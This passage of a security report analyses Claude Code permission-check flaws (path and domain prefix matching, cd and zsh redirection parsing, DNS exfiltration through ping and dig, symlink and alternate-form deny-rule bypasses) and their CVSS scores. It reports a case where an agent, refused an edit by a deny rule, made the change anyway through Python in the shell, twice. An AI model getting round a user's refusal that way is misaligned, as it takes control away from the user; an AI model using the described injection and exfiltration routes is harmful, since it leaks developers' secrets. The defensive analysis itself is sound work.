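Adding a slash to the end of the folder's path before comparing the text would correct the second row but not the third. The fourth row shows the opposite error, because the text comparison would cause a needless prompt for a file inside the project.

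Resolving a path is not simple either, because one folder can have several names. On Windows, `\\localhost\C$` is another way to write `C:\`, and Claude Code's check on deletions has recognised that spelling only since version 2.1.292. The location a path leads to can also change after the check and before a program uses it. Anthropic says that when Claude Code's own file tools open an approved file, they confirm that the path still leads to the approved location. But with a shell command, the shell or the program it runs opens the file after the check has finished.

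Anthropic had made the same mistake with web addresses. Before version 1.0.111, Claude Code decided whether a site was on its trusted list by checking how the address began, according to stack.watch's entry for CVE-2026-24052. The end of a domain name identifies its owner, so `docs.python.org.example.com` belongs to whoever owns `example.com`, not to the Python project. Anthropic had fixed the folder check many releases earlier, so it evidently either missed the similar check for web addresses or did not repair it immediately.

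### Finding out where a write will land

A correct comparison is useful only if the check starts from the right path. The three later advisories all concern commands that wrote to places the user had not approved. In each case, the check did not account for something that helps determine where a shell sends its output.

In CVE-2026-25723, the limits failed when commands were combined. In `echo "draft one" | sed 's/one/two/'`, the shell feeds the output of `echo` into `sed`, which prints `draft two`. `sed` usually takes the name of a file to work on, but here the text comes through the pipe and the command names no file. NVD's *CVE-2026-25723 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, records that Claude Code did not properly validate `sed` when a command piped it together with `echo`. Attackers could use this to write to `.claude` and to paths outside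 the project. The entry doesn't give the exact cause, but Anthropic had probably designed its check for `sed` commands that stand alone. It had already fixed one misreading of `sed` in version 2.0.31, and it fixed this one in 2.0.55.

This flaw depended on `acceptEdits` mode. In Manual mode, a `sed` command that writes to a file should bring up a prompt wherever the file is, so the user can still refuse if Claude Code gets the location wrong. `acceptEdits` removes the prompt for seven file commands (`mkdir`, `touch`, `rm`, `rmdir`, `mv`, `cp` and `sed`) when they stay inside the working directories and away from protected paths. If Claude Code gets the location wrong in this mode, the command runs without a prompt.

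In CVE-2026-25722, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.0.57, Claude Code failed to validate changes of folder properly when a command combined them with writes. A command that moved into the protected folder `.claude` could therefore create or modify files there without the user's confirmation (OSV, *GHSA-66q4-vfjg-2qhh*, 2026). Suppose Ana's session is in `/home/ana/app` and the model proposes `cd docs && ls > list.txt`. The file name is relative, so the shell writes to `/home/ana/app/docs/list.txt`. A check that resolved `list.txt` from the folder where the session started would examine `/home/ana/app/list.txt` instead. The error is harmless here because both locations are ordinary project folders, but it matters when the `cd` leads into a protected folder.

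Following each `cd` and resolving later paths from the new folder is an obvious but unreliable repair, because a command's text doesn't always show which folder the shell will be in. In `cd docs; ls > list.txt`, the second command runs even if `docs` doesn't exist, and the list then ends up in the original folder. With `&&` instead of the semicolon, the second command would run only if the `cd` succeeded. In `(cd docs && ls) > list.txt`, the `cd` affects only the commands inside the brackets, so the shell lists the contents of `docs` but writes the list in the original folder. If the `cd` takes its destination from a variable, the new folder depends on a value that may not appear in the command.

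Anthropic says that Claude Code now asks for approval when a command combines `cd` with redirected output and Claude Code can't determine which folder the output file belongs to. The rule for input is stricter. A command that reads a file through `<` by a relative path after a `cd` needs approval even when an allow rule covers the file. Anthropic exempts output sent to `/dev/null`, which discards whatever is written to it, because that path doesn't depend on the current folder. Developers often use it to hide error messages, so the exemption avoids many needless prompts.

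The last of the three advisories, CVE-2026-24053, concerned zsh. In shell terms, `ls > list.txt` clobbers `list.txt` if it replaces an existing file. Bash and zsh both have a setting that forbids this and special redirection signs that override the setting, but zsh accepts more of these signs. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) reports that a flaw in how Claude Code parsed zsh's clobber syntax could let a command write outside the working folder without a prompt. The check has to recognise the redirection sign to find the file that a line writes to. If it misreads the sign, it may test the wrong filename or none.

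GitLab describes this in its entry as a "Bash command validation flaw", which matches the tool's name, but zsh ran the command. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.74 and has not published how. Its current rules on wrappers mention `noglob` and `nocorrect`, two words with a special meaning in zsh, so the check now makes at least some allowance for zsh. The sandbox doesn't need such rules because the operating system checks a file's real location when a program tries to open it.

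### Who was exposed

None of the four flaws gave an attacker access to a machine directly. Each advisory lists conditions that had to hold first.

| Flaw | Fixed in | Conditions for an attack |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| CVE-2025-54794 | 0.2.111 | Untrusted content in the context window, and a folder whose path begins with the same text as the working folder's, or the ability to create one |
| CVE-2026-25723 | 2.0.55 | The ability to run commands through Claude Code, with `acceptEdits` mode on |
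| CVE-2026-25722 | 2.0.57 | Untrusted content in the context window |
| CVE-2026-24053 | 2.0.74 | Untrusted content in the context window, and a user whose shell is zsh |

CVE-2026-25722 exposed the most people because it required no particular mode, shell or folder arrangement. It could affect anyone whose session read text from a stranger.

Most developers on a Mac met the zsh condition by default, because zsh has been the standard shell on macOS since 2019. Most Linux users did not, since their standard shell is usually Bash. Many developers probably met the condition about a neighbouring folder too, since they often keep an old copy or a second version of a project next to the current one. An attacker would still have needed to know or guess that folder's name.

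The flaw that required `acceptEdits` mode had the narrowest condition. Everyone started in manual mode at the time, so it affected only people who had switched to that mode. Its advisory omits the usual phrase about untrusted content and instead lists the requirement that the attacker can run commands through Claude Code. An outsider would most naturally get that ability through prompt injection, so the practical difference is probably small.

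The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency assessed three of the flaws, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-54794*, *CVE-2026-25722* and *CVE-2026-25723* include its findings. The agency recorded no exploitation of any of them and judged that attackers could not automate the attacks, but it rated the technical impact of a successful attack as total. It made these assessments within a day of publication, so they don't cover any later attacks on people who had not updated.

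## How could commands listed as safe send file contents off the machine?

Claude Code runs read-only commands without asking because they can't change anything on the local disk. But a program can leave every file unchanged and still send text, such as a developer's access key, to a stranger's computer.

Security specialists distinguish integrity, which means that nobody has altered the data, from confidentiality, which means that nobody has read it without permission. The unapproved writes to `.claude` mainly threatened integrity. By contrast, NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* lists that vulnerability's impact as high for confidentiality and none for integrity or the machine's availability.

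The difference shows up in very ordinary commands.

| Command | Changes files? | Sends anything to another computer? |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| `cat notes.txt` | No | Normally not |
| `mkdir docs` | Yes | No |
| `curl https://example.com` | No, it prints the page | Yes, a request for the page |
| `ping example.com` | No | Yes, a lookup of the name, then test messages |

A list of safe commands based only on the middle column would include the last two. Anthropic's stated reason for blocking `curl` in 2025 was the web content it could bring in, not the text it could send out. `ping` checks whether another computer responds, fetches no content, and doesn't look like a tool for moving data.

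### What a name lookup reveals

Computers find one another by numeric addresses, while people use names such as `example.com`. The domain name system, or DNS, translates between them. When a developer runs `ping example.com`, roughly this happens:

1. `ping` asks the operating system for the numeric address, and the operating system passes the name to a resolver. This is a server that an internet provider, an employer or a public service operates.
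2. If the resolver has no stored answer, it works out which servers are responsible for the name. It starts at the right-hand end, where the servers for `com` direct it to the servers for `example.com`.
3. The resolver puts the question to those servers, which the owner of `example.com` either runs or pays somebody to run.
4. The answer comes back, and `ping` contacts the address.

In step 3, the full name reaches the domain owner's servers. If somebody looks up `printer-3.example.com`, the owner of `example.com` can learn that someone asked about `printer-3`, even if no such name exists. A lookup therefore sends a short message to the domain's owner, whether or not the person intended to send one. DNS limits a name to about 250 characters, which is enough for a password or an access key.

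DNS lookups also attract little attention, since almost everything a computer does on the network begins with one. The resolver contacts the domain owner's server on behalf of the developer's machine, so a firewall that blocks connections to unfamiliar machines will often let the lookup through. On a typical laptop, the command check may have been the only control that could have stopped it.

### A default allowlist that was too broad

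According to OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), the list of commands that Claude Code considered safe was too broad in CVE-2025-55284, so an attacker could have Claude Code read a file and send its contents over the network without the user confirming either step. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.4. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, the researcher reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and asked Anthropic to require approval for `ping`, `nslookup`, `dig` and `host`, and Anthropic reported a fix on 6 June.

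The last three of those programs look up domain names. A developer might use them to find out why a website won't load. None of them writes to a file in normal use, so they belonged on the list if the only test was whether a command changes the local disk.

OSV classifies the flaw as operating-system command injection, the same category as the misreading of `echo`. The category fits poorly, because the description doesn't mention a parsing error. Even with a flawless parser, Claude Code would have identified `ping`, found it on the list and approved it. Anthropic's parsing repairs from the same period therefore could not have fixed the flaw, which required correcting the list itself.

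### Two ordinary steps

The harm came from combining two steps that are routine on their own, reading a file and looking up a hostname, so that the file's contents became part of the lookup. A coding agent reads files all day, and asking for permission each time would be needless.

Approving a compound command because every part qualifies as safe works for preventing file changes. If no command on a line writes anything, and the line doesn't redirect output to a file, the whole line writes nothing. The same reasoning fails for preventing disclosure, because a command that can read a secret and another that can send text are each harmless alone but can together send the secret off the machine.

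Examining the whole line at once would catch some of these combinations, but the two steps don't have to be on one line. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code's own tool for reading files needs no approval inside the working directory. Whatever it reads goes into the context window. If the model later writes some of that text into a command, nothing in the command marks it as having come from a file. To know the text's origin, a check would have to trace it through the model, and a language model's output carries no record of where its text came from.

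An attack of this kind therefore needs three things: a stranger's text in the context window, a file worth stealing that the agent can read, and a way to send data out without approval. The first two are hard to remove from an agent whose job is to read code, much of it written by other people, which leaves the third as the one to block.

### Trusted web addresses

Besides the Bash tool, data can leave the machine through Claude Code's WebFetch tool, which takes a web address and a question, fetches the page and, for most pages, gives the model an answer rather than the full text. In Manual mode, WebFetch asks the user first, except for a built-in set of documentation sites, because a developer's agent may consult them many times a day.

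Fetching a page also sends data to the server. For example, a request for `https://example.com/search?q=parsers` sends the word `parsers`. If the model has a list of sites it may read without asking, it can also send text to those sites without asking, so security depends on recognising them correctly.

Before version 1.0.111, Claude Code checked only the beginning of an address when deciding whether to trust it, a flaw recorded as CVE-2026-24052. According to OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), the trusted names included `docs.python.org` and `modelcontextprotocol.io`, the site of a standard for connecting agents to other software. An attacker who registered a domain beginning with one of these names could receive requests that the user had never approved. The entry omits the usual condition that an attacker must get untrusted content into the model's context, but the model would still need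 a reason to request the attacker's address, most likely injected text.

The folder check had also failed by comparing opening characters, but the mistake is worse with host names, because a host name ends with its most general part, while a path begins with it. In `docs.python.org`, `org` is the broadest part, `python.org` is a domain that an organisation has registered under it, and `docs` is a name that the organisation chose. The owner of a domain can put any text to the left of it, including somebody else's name, so an attacker can choose the opening characters.

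To compare host names correctly, a program has to:

1. Extract the host name from the address, leaving out the `https://`, the page and anything else around it.
2. Put it in a standard form. Capital letters make no difference in host names, and neither does a dot at the very end.
3. Split it at the dots and compare the parts from the right. For an exact match, all the parts must agree and neither name may have any left over.

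Comparing the last characters instead of the first causes different errors. The table shows the results of all three tests for a rule that trusts only `example.com`.

| Host name in the address | Begins with `example.com`? | Ends with `example.com`? | Same host? |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| `example.com` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `example.com.example.org` | Yes | No | No, it belongs to `example.org` |
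| `notexample.com` | No | Yes | No, it is a separate domain |
| `api.example.com` | No | Yes | No, though it has the same owner |
| `Example.com.` | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic now makes users specify whether a rule for `example.com` should also cover subdomains such as `api.example.com`. The rule `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` covers only that host, while `WebFetch(domain:*.example.com)` covers subdomains at any depth but not `example.com` itself. An asterisk elsewhere, as in `example.*`, can't match across a dot, so it covers `example.org` but not `example.attacker.com`. These wildcards have worked for fetches since version 2.1.172.

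WebFetch also doesn't automatically follow a redirect to a different host. It reports the new address to the model, which has to make a second request, so a redirect from a trusted site doesn't make the destination trusted. NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail* classifies the flaw as redirection to an untrusted site, but describes a faulty comparison of host names.

Matching a host name correctly isn't always enough to make a request safe. The built-in list included `huggingface.co`, where anybody can publish AI models and data. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) reports that Claude Code approved every page on the site, including pages that an attacker had put there, and that requests for those pages could serve as a hidden channel for sending out files, environment variables or command output. The approval also overrode the tool restrictions that a user can set when starting Claude Code. The mistake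 was to trust the whole site because its operator was respectable. GitLab's first category for the flaw is a permissive list of allowed inputs, which would also have suited CVE-2025-55284.

The flaw was present from version 0.2.54 until 2.1.163, so it remained after both earlier fixes. Anthropic had fixed an overly broad list of programs and a faulty way of matching sites, but neither fix required anyone to check what a stranger could do on each trusted site.

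### What a shorter list can and can't do

The reporter proposed fixing the DNS flaw by removing the four programs from the list. OSV doesn't specify what Anthropic changed in 1.0.4. Anthropic's current documentation names fourteen read-only commands, not counting git's, and none of the four is among them, but it gives these as examples, not as the full list.

Removing a program from the safe list is blunt, but it works better for this problem than checking the program's arguments. With `find`, a check can approve the options that only search and require permission for those that delete. Host names can't be divided this way, because any name the model is free to choose can carry information, and an ordinary name looks much like one that does. A check could safely approve only names fixed in advance, such as `localhost`, which refers to the machine itself.

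The change adds a prompt each time somebody diagnoses a network fault. Most programming tasks need `grep` far more often than `dig`, so this is a minor inconvenience for most developers, and auto mode reduces it further. People who administer networks will notice it more, and they can remove the prompt with a rule such as `Bash(dig *)`. That rule reopens the channel on their machines, so injected text could again cause Claude Code to send data out through `dig`.

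In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes building templates of more than eighty rules, including one for `dig`, and spending a week trying different forms of wildcard. When the prompts continued, the developer replaced the whole set with a broad allowance. One person's experience can't show how common this reaction is, but it does show how a shorter built-in list can leave a user with less protection than a longer one, if the extra prompts push that user into allowing nearly everything.

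Several other channels don't depend on the four programs at all:

- **Approved commands.** Once a user has allowed `npm test`, the project's test script can contact any server. Anthropic also warns that, outside the sandbox, blocking WebFetch doesn't stop Claude from reaching any address with `curl` or `wget` if the user allows Bash commands.
- **Files on other computers.** On macOS and Linux, a path such as `/net/fileserver/notes.txt` can refer to a file on another machine, and merely looking it up can contact that machine. Claude Code's file-reading tools ask before opening such a path, and since version 2.1.292 neither an allow rule nor a hook nor the classifier can answer in the user's place.
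- **WebDAV on Windows.** This is an old method of opening remote folders as if they were local. Anthropic advises against enabling it, because it may let Claude Code trigger network requests that bypass the permission system.
- **Remote Docker servers.** Docker runs programs in containers, and some of its commands only display information. Claude Code asks before running one of these if it selects a different Docker server, which may be on another computer.

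The built-in list of web hosts also remains. A user who doesn't want to rely on it can write an ask or deny rule for any site on the list, and that rule takes precedence.

Anthropic's web fetch tool, a separate product for developers who build software on Claude, applies a different restriction, on where an address may come from. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can't construct addresses and can fetch only those that the user supplied or that appeared in earlier search or fetch results. This keeps Claude from writing a secret into an address, so it works even for a site that nobody has vetted. Anthropic says that some risk remains, and the choice between two supplied addresses can reveal information. In Claude Code, the address can come from the user or from Claude. Under the stricter rule, a coding agent could no longer work out and fetch the address of, for instance, the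 documentation for a particular version of a library.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the sandbox's network proxy restricts the domains that shell commands can connect to, whichever program makes the connection. Anthropic notes that the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit WebFetch, which follows the permission rules instead.

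## Why did deny rules not always deny?

A deny rule lets the user refuse permission in advance. Somebody who denies `Bash(git push *)` expects that Claude Code will never push their code, whatever the model proposes. Anthropic encouraged this expectation in a May 2026 copy of its documentation, which said that deny rules block Claude "from even attempting" to reach restricted resources.

A deny rule blocks a tool call only if the call matches it. If a call has the same effect but does not match, Claude Code goes on to check the other rules and the permission mode, and may run it. Some of the resulting gaps were flaws, which Anthropic has fixed. Others follow from how rules work, and Anthropic documents them as limits.

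### What a deny rule matches

A deny rule can name a whole tool, a pattern of commands or a path. A rule on a whole tool is the most reliable because Claude Code doesn't have to compare individual commands with a pattern, but another tool may still do similar work. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic changed one function of the Monitor tool, which streams events from background scripts, so that a deny rule on all Bash commands also blocks that function. Few developers can deny all Bash commands, because Claude Code needs the Bash tool to run their tests.

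Claude Code matches a command pattern against the text of a command after splitting compound commands and removing wrappers. It matches a path rule by location, and the first characters of the path determine which folder the rule protects.

| Deny rule | What it protects |
| :-- | :-- |
| `Read(./secrets/**)` | `secrets` under the folder the session is in at that moment |
| `Read(/secrets/**)` in a project's settings | `secrets` under the session's main folder, normally the one where it started |
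| `Read(/secrets/**)` in the user's own settings | `secrets` under `~/.claude` |
| `Read(~/secrets/**)` | `secrets` in the home folder |
| `Read(//srv/secrets/**)` | `/srv/secrets` |

A user can easily write a rule that protects the wrong folder, or nothing. Anthropic warns that Claude Code accepts a deny rule such as `Grep(docs/**)` but doesn't apply it when the Grep tool searches `docs`. The user has to write `Read(docs/**)` instead. A `.claudeignore` file, which some users might expect to hide files from Claude Code, has no effect.

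*Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes a failure of the type of rule in the table's first row. The project had two repositories, one for code and one for training material, each with a folder called `content`. The settings in the code repository included `Edit(./content/**)`, to stop the agent from changing that repository's folder. The session started there and then moved to the other repository, where the rule applied to the other `content` folder. It blocked the folder where the agent was supposed to work and no longer protected the one in the code repository. A rule to keep the agent from reading the code repository's `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords, had the same fault.

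The agent's response matters more for judging how much protection a deny rule gives. When Claude Code refused the edit, the agent said it would make the same change through the shell, and did so with Python. When it was refused again later, it worked around the refusal again, then admitted that it should have asked first.

### Other ways to the same result

Python worked because Claude Code has two routes to a file, as the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* explains. The built-in file tools run inside Claude Code, so it can identify exactly which file they will open. Shell commands run as separate programs, and Claude Code has only their text to check.

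Anthropic has extended the file rules to part of the second route. A Read or Edit deny rule also covers shell commands that Claude Code recognises as working on files, such as `cat`, `head` and `sed`, and files that a command line redirects to or from. It doesn't cover scripts that open the file themselves, or a search through a whole folder, which reads the file without naming it.

Rules on commands have a similar limit, because a rule names a program and the user usually cares about an effect. If a user denies `Bash(ls *)` to stop the agent from listing the files in a folder, the agent could still list them with `find .` or a short Python program. To prevent the listing, the user would have to name every program that can produce one. Chen and Lin's study of published blocklists showed that people seldom manage this.

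A deny rule can also miss the program it names. Anthropic describes a deny rule on a command as covering "the invocation Claude usually produces". If the model writes the program's full path or has a second shell start it, the text no longer matches. Anthropic has closed some of these gaps. Since version 2.1.113, deny rules have matched commands that start through `sudo`, `env` and similar programs, according to its April 2026 release notes. *Claude Code permission rules*, published by developers under the name rulestack, reports a September 2026 test on version 2.1.278 in which a deny rule on `git push` stopped 8 of 14 forms of the command. Another 5 reached the remote repository, and 1 failed for unrelated reasons. The testers picked the forms to probe the rule, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary push gets past it.

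### One file with two names

A file can also have more than one name, because a symbolic link points from one path to another. If `latest.txt` is a link to `reports/november.txt`, a program that opens `latest.txt` reads the November report. Developers use links to avoid keeping copies, and git can store them, so a stranger's project may contain some.

Suppose the user has denied `Read(./reports/**)` and `latest.txt` is a link to a file in that directory. A check that looks only at the requested path will allow the read, because `latest.txt` doesn't match the rule.

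According to OSV's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025), Claude Code "failed to account for symlinks" when checking deny rules, so it could still reach a denied file through a link. Anthropic fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-59829, in version 1.0.120 and published the advisory on 3 October 2025.

Four months later Anthropic published another advisory with almost the same description. CVE Program's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-25724, reports that versions before 2.1.7 "failed to strictly enforce" deny rules for files reached through symbolic links, so Claude Code could read a file the user had denied it access to. Both flaws scored 2.3 out of 10, although GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) gives the second a score of 7.5 under an older version of CVSS.

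The word "strictly" suggests that the check was partly working by then but missed certain cases. Either the first fix was incomplete, or a later code change undid part of it. The CVE record lists every version before 2.1.7 as affected, including those with the first fix, which points to an incomplete fix. This is weak evidence, though, because databases often list all earlier versions when nobody has established which version introduced a flaw.

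Links continued to cause trouble after both advisories, according to later release notes. In version 2.1.251, from August 2026, Anthropic fixed Claude Code's own search tools, Grep and Glob, which had not applied Read deny rules to files they reached through a link in the search path. Before version 2.1.268, the reverse case also failed. On a Mac, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`, and a rule that denied `/etc` didn't apply to a request for `/private/etc`. The first fix probably repaired the reported case without covering every way Claude Code opens a file.

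A complete check of a path has several steps:

1. Take the path the model asked for, and work out the real location it leads to.
2. Work out the real location of the path in the rule as well.
3. Refuse if the rule matches either the requested path or the real one.
4. When the tool opens the file, confirm that the path still leads to the same place.

Version 2.1.251 also fixed a failure at the last step in the file tools. When the first step is impossible, for example because two links point to each other, the tools refuse the operation.

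### Refusing or asking when the check reaches its limit

Claude Code has normally asked the user for permission when it can't fully analyse a shell command. In April 2026 the security firm Adversa AI reported in *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* that a very long compound command triggered an ordinary permission prompt when a deny rule should have blocked it. In an update on 4 April, Adversa AI said that this was fixed in version 2.1.90, which Anthropic's release notes date to 1 April.

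Analysing every part of a very long line had frozen the interface, so Anthropic's developers limited the analysis and chose to have Claude Code ask for permission past that limit. A comment in the leaked code described this as a "safe default, we can't prove safety, so we prompt". SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* reports that Claude Code therefore asked for permission when it should have denied the command.

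The comment is right about most commands. If no rule covers a command, asking is stricter than running it. But asking is weaker than refusing, and an unfinished check doesn't show whether the complete check would have required asking or refusing.

| What a complete check would have done | Result of asking | Result of refusing |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Run the command | A needless prompt | Claude Code blocks harmless work |
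| Ask the user | Correct | The user never gets to decide |
| Refuse the command | The user may approve something they had forbidden | Correct |

Adversa AI proposed either refusing every command past the limit or, preferably, comparing all the parts with the deny rules first and limiting only the slower analysis. The second proposal avoids most of the dilemma, because comparing text with a few patterns takes little time. It also undercuts Adversa AI's explanation that the flaw arose because security checks use up paid model processing. The command check is ordinary program code, and the frozen interface is enough to explain the limit. Comparing the deny rules first doesn't help when Claude Code can't parse a line, because it can't tell where each command begins. It still has to choose between refusing those lines and asking the user.

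How much protection a prompt gives depends on who answers it. Adversa AI argued that nobody reads prompts in unattended sessions. It also argued that a developer had no way of knowing that the rule had failed, which goes too far, because the prompt in its own test included a notice that the command had too many parts to check individually. But the prompt left out what the user most needed to know, that they had a rule against one of those parts. In auto mode, which Anthropic has made the usual starting mode, the classifier answers instead of a person. It may judge well, but the user wrote the rule so that the command would be blocked without any judgement.

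Refusing a command has a drawback besides the blocked work. The refusal goes back to the model instead of bringing in a person, as a prompt would, and the model then looks for another way to finish the task. In Bell Main's session, this led the agent to use Python.

Anthropic has since moved towards refusing rather than asking, at least where a rule or a known danger is involved. In April 2026 it fixed two other cases in which a denial turned into a prompt. One involved certain commands that combined a pipe with `cd` (version 2.1.98), and the other involved a user's own hook, which could downgrade the denial (version 2.1.101). On 22 October it changed the safeguard against destructive deletions for sessions that bypass permissions in the desktop app and VS Code. Claude Code now refuses such a deletion and suggests a rewrite, so an unattended session can carry on. Version 2.1.288 had already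 closed a gap that let some deletions of critical folders escape this safeguard, according to Windows Forum's *Claude Code 2.1.288 Fixes Dangerous rm Bypass, but npm Stable Lags* (2026). In November Anthropic added a setting, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, that turns every prompt into a refusal, but it is off by default.

### A guard against mistakes or a boundary?

Deny rules can be useful even though a determined attacker can get around many of them. A command that a model runs by mistake is not deliberately disguised, so it normally takes the form that the rule covers. Such mistakes can do serious damage. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a clash between variables, with no attacker involved. A deny rule on `rm` would stop this kind of accident if the deletion took its usual form.

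A deny rule can also steer an agent towards a better method. In September 2025 Chris Richardson, a consultant on software architecture, recommended a deny rule for `git commit`. Claude Code typically tried `git commit` first, was refused, and then used a commit tool that Richardson had approved. When the project's automatic checks rejected a commit, it tried to fix the failing tests, and Richardson had not seen it delete the checks or the tests. The model's habit of looking for another way helped the user here because there was an approved alternative.

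The case against deny rules is that they look stronger than they are. The University of Vermont calls a deny rule from an organisation's administrators "absolute" and recommends one for any path that Claude should never touch. The rule is absolute in that users can't override it, but it doesn't stop a script from opening the file. The university cautions that a control on one route to a file doesn't automatically cover the other, but a hurried reader could easily remember only "absolute". Adversa AI says the long-command flaw affected only people who had written deny rules, the users who had taken the most trouble over security.

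Bell Main's experience also weakens the argument that deny rules work against mistakes, since the agent got around the rule with no attacker involved. Even without a slip or an attack, an agent can get around a rule because it takes the refusal to apply to one tool and not to the result. In version 2.1.281, Anthropic tried to correct this reading by changing the message Claude receives after a denial in auto mode to explain that the denial covers the outcome and not only the exact command. It withdrew the change on 7 October 2026 without giving a reason.

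Even within Claude Code, a mod, which is an add-on that can take part in permission decisions, can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. By default, mods can't do this on a machine with settings from an organisation's administrators, or in a session that uses a Team or Enterprise login. Individual developers with neither have to trust the mods they install not to override their deny rules.

On balance, a deny rule on a command is worth having as a strong hint to the agent, and it will catch most ordinary slips, but it is a poor choice as the only protection against something that must not happen. Anthropic's documentation now comes close to this position. The May copy already warned that patterns on a command's arguments are fragile and that scripts bypass the file rules. The November version dropped the phrase about "even attempting" and added a section on what a command rule doesn't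 match.

Anthropic recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold however a command is written. The sandbox also applies the paths from the permission rules, so a deny rule on a folder can stop a Python script as well as the built-in tools. To restrict web access, Anthropic suggests denying `curl` and `wget`, allowing chosen sites through WebFetch, and adding the sandbox's list of permitted domains if the restriction must be firm.

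For checks that need the user's own logic, Anthropic recommends a hook that reads the whole command before it runs. By default, a hook blocks an action only if it exits with one particular code, and the action goes ahead if the hook crashes. Bell Main's hooks also let everything through when a helper program was missing. Since 8 October 2026, users have been able to set a hook to block the action if the hook fails.

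Bell Main held off on the obvious correction to the folder rule, removing the dot, until it could be tested. The planned test starts a fresh session and tries both an edit and a shell write to the protected folder from the top of the project, a subfolder and the other repository. Claude Code has to deny every attempt.

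## How severe were the flaws rated, and when did the fixes reach users?

Anthropic published twelve advisories on the command check between August 2025 and February 2026. The table lists them in the order the flaws were fixed. Each score comes from Anthropic's advisory, and each date is when the flaw's public record appeared.

| CVE number | What failed | Score | Fixed in | Published |
| :-- | :-- | --: | :-- | :-- |
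| CVE-2025-54794 | Compared folders by their opening characters | 7.7 | 0.2.111 | 5 August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-55284 | Treated too many commands as safe | 7.1 | 1.0.4 | 16 August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-54795 | Misread a command involving `echo` | 8.7 | 1.0.20 | 5 August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-66032 | Misread word breaks and short options | 8.7 | 1.0.93 | 3 December 2025 |
| CVE-2025-58764 | Misread a command involving `rg` | 8.7 | 1.0.105 | 10 September 2025 |
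| CVE-2025-59829 | Ignored symbolic links in deny rules | 2.3 | 1.0.120 | 3 October 2025 |
| CVE-2025-64755 | Passed a writing `sed` command as read-only | 8.7 | 2.0.31 | 21 November 2025 |
| CVE-2026-25723 | Missed writes when `echo` fed `sed` | 7.7 | 2.0.55 | 6 February 2026 |
| CVE-2026-25722 | Lost track of a change of folder | 7.7 | 2.0.57 | 6 February 2026 |
| CVE-2026-24887 | Misread a command involving `find` | 7.7 | 2.0.72 | 3 February 2026 |
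| CVE-2026-24053 | Misread zsh's redirection signs | 7.7 | 2.0.74 | 3 February 2026 |
| CVE-2026-25724 | Still missed some symbolic links in deny rules | 2.3 | 2.1.7 | 6 February 2026 |

Version 2.1.7 and later versions contain all twelve fixes. Dates can differ slightly between databases. For example, MITRE dates the record of the allowlist flaw, CVE-2025-55284, to 16 August 2025, two days before OSV's entry.

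CVSS scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or above as critical. By Anthropic's scores, ten of the flaws are high, the two in the deny rules are low, and none is critical.

### How CVSS 4.0 arrives at a score

A CVSS score summarizes a vector, a row of short codes that each record the answer to one question about a flaw. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains the standard, and all twelve advisories use version 4.0. The table gives the answers for four of the flaws, with each question's code in brackets.

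| Question | `echo` (8.7) | `find` (7.7) | Allowlist (7.1) | Second deny-rule flaw (2.3) |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Where can the attacker act from? (AV) | Across a network | Across a network | Across a network | Across a network |
| Must the attacker defeat a specific defence? (AC) | No | No | No | No |
| Must some other circumstance hold first? (AT) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the attacker need an account? (PR) | No | No | No | No |
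| Must a user take part? (UI) | Passively | Passively | Passively | Passively |
| Harm to confidentiality (VC) | High | High | High | Low |
| Harm to integrity (VI) | High | High | None | Low |
| Harm to availability (VA) | High | High | None | Low |
| Harm to other systems (SC, SI, SA) | None | None | None | None |

A user takes part passively by doing something ordinary, such as asking Claude Code to summarise a project, without knowing that it helps the attacker. Taking part actively would mean a deliberate step, such as dismissing a warning. The `echo` flaw scores below the maximum because the attack needs a user to take part and does no harm to other systems. The same vector would score 9.3 if the attack needed no user, and 10, the maximum, if it also did high harm to other systems.

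CVSS 4.0 bases its scores on a table instead of a simple formula. FIRST built the table by sorting the possible vectors into 270 groups and asking experts to compare their severity. A vector gets its group's score, with a small adjustment for its position in the group, so similar vectors can get the same score. For example, Anthropic rated the harm to availability as none for the first deny-rule flaw and low for the second, but both score 2.3.

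The allowlist flaw harmed only confidentiality, which lowers its score to 7.1. The WebFetch flaw with trusted web addresses also exposed data without changing it, and MITRE's *Claude Code has a Domain Validation Bypass* (2026) gives it the same vector and score.

The one-point gap between `echo` and `find` is harder to justify. Anthropic describes both flaws as parsing errors that let an untrusted command run, and says that exploiting either one requires the ability to get untrusted content into the context window. But OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026) includes an attack requirement in the vector for `find`, while MITRE's record for `echo` has none.

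The other advisories suggest why the `find` flaw scored 7.7 and the `echo` flaw 8.7. Only two of the 2025 advisories have an attack requirement, and each of those flaws depended on something already on the machine, either a neighbouring folder with a similar name or a symbolic link to the denied file. All five from 2026 have one. They include the change-of-folder flaw, for which OSV gives the same vector as for `find` and Anthropic names no condition beyond untrusted content. Whoever scored the 2026 advisories had probably begun to count the need for untrusted content as an attack requirement. If so, the `find` flaw was no milder than the `echo` flaw, and its lower score reflects a change in scoring practice.

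### What other scorers assumed

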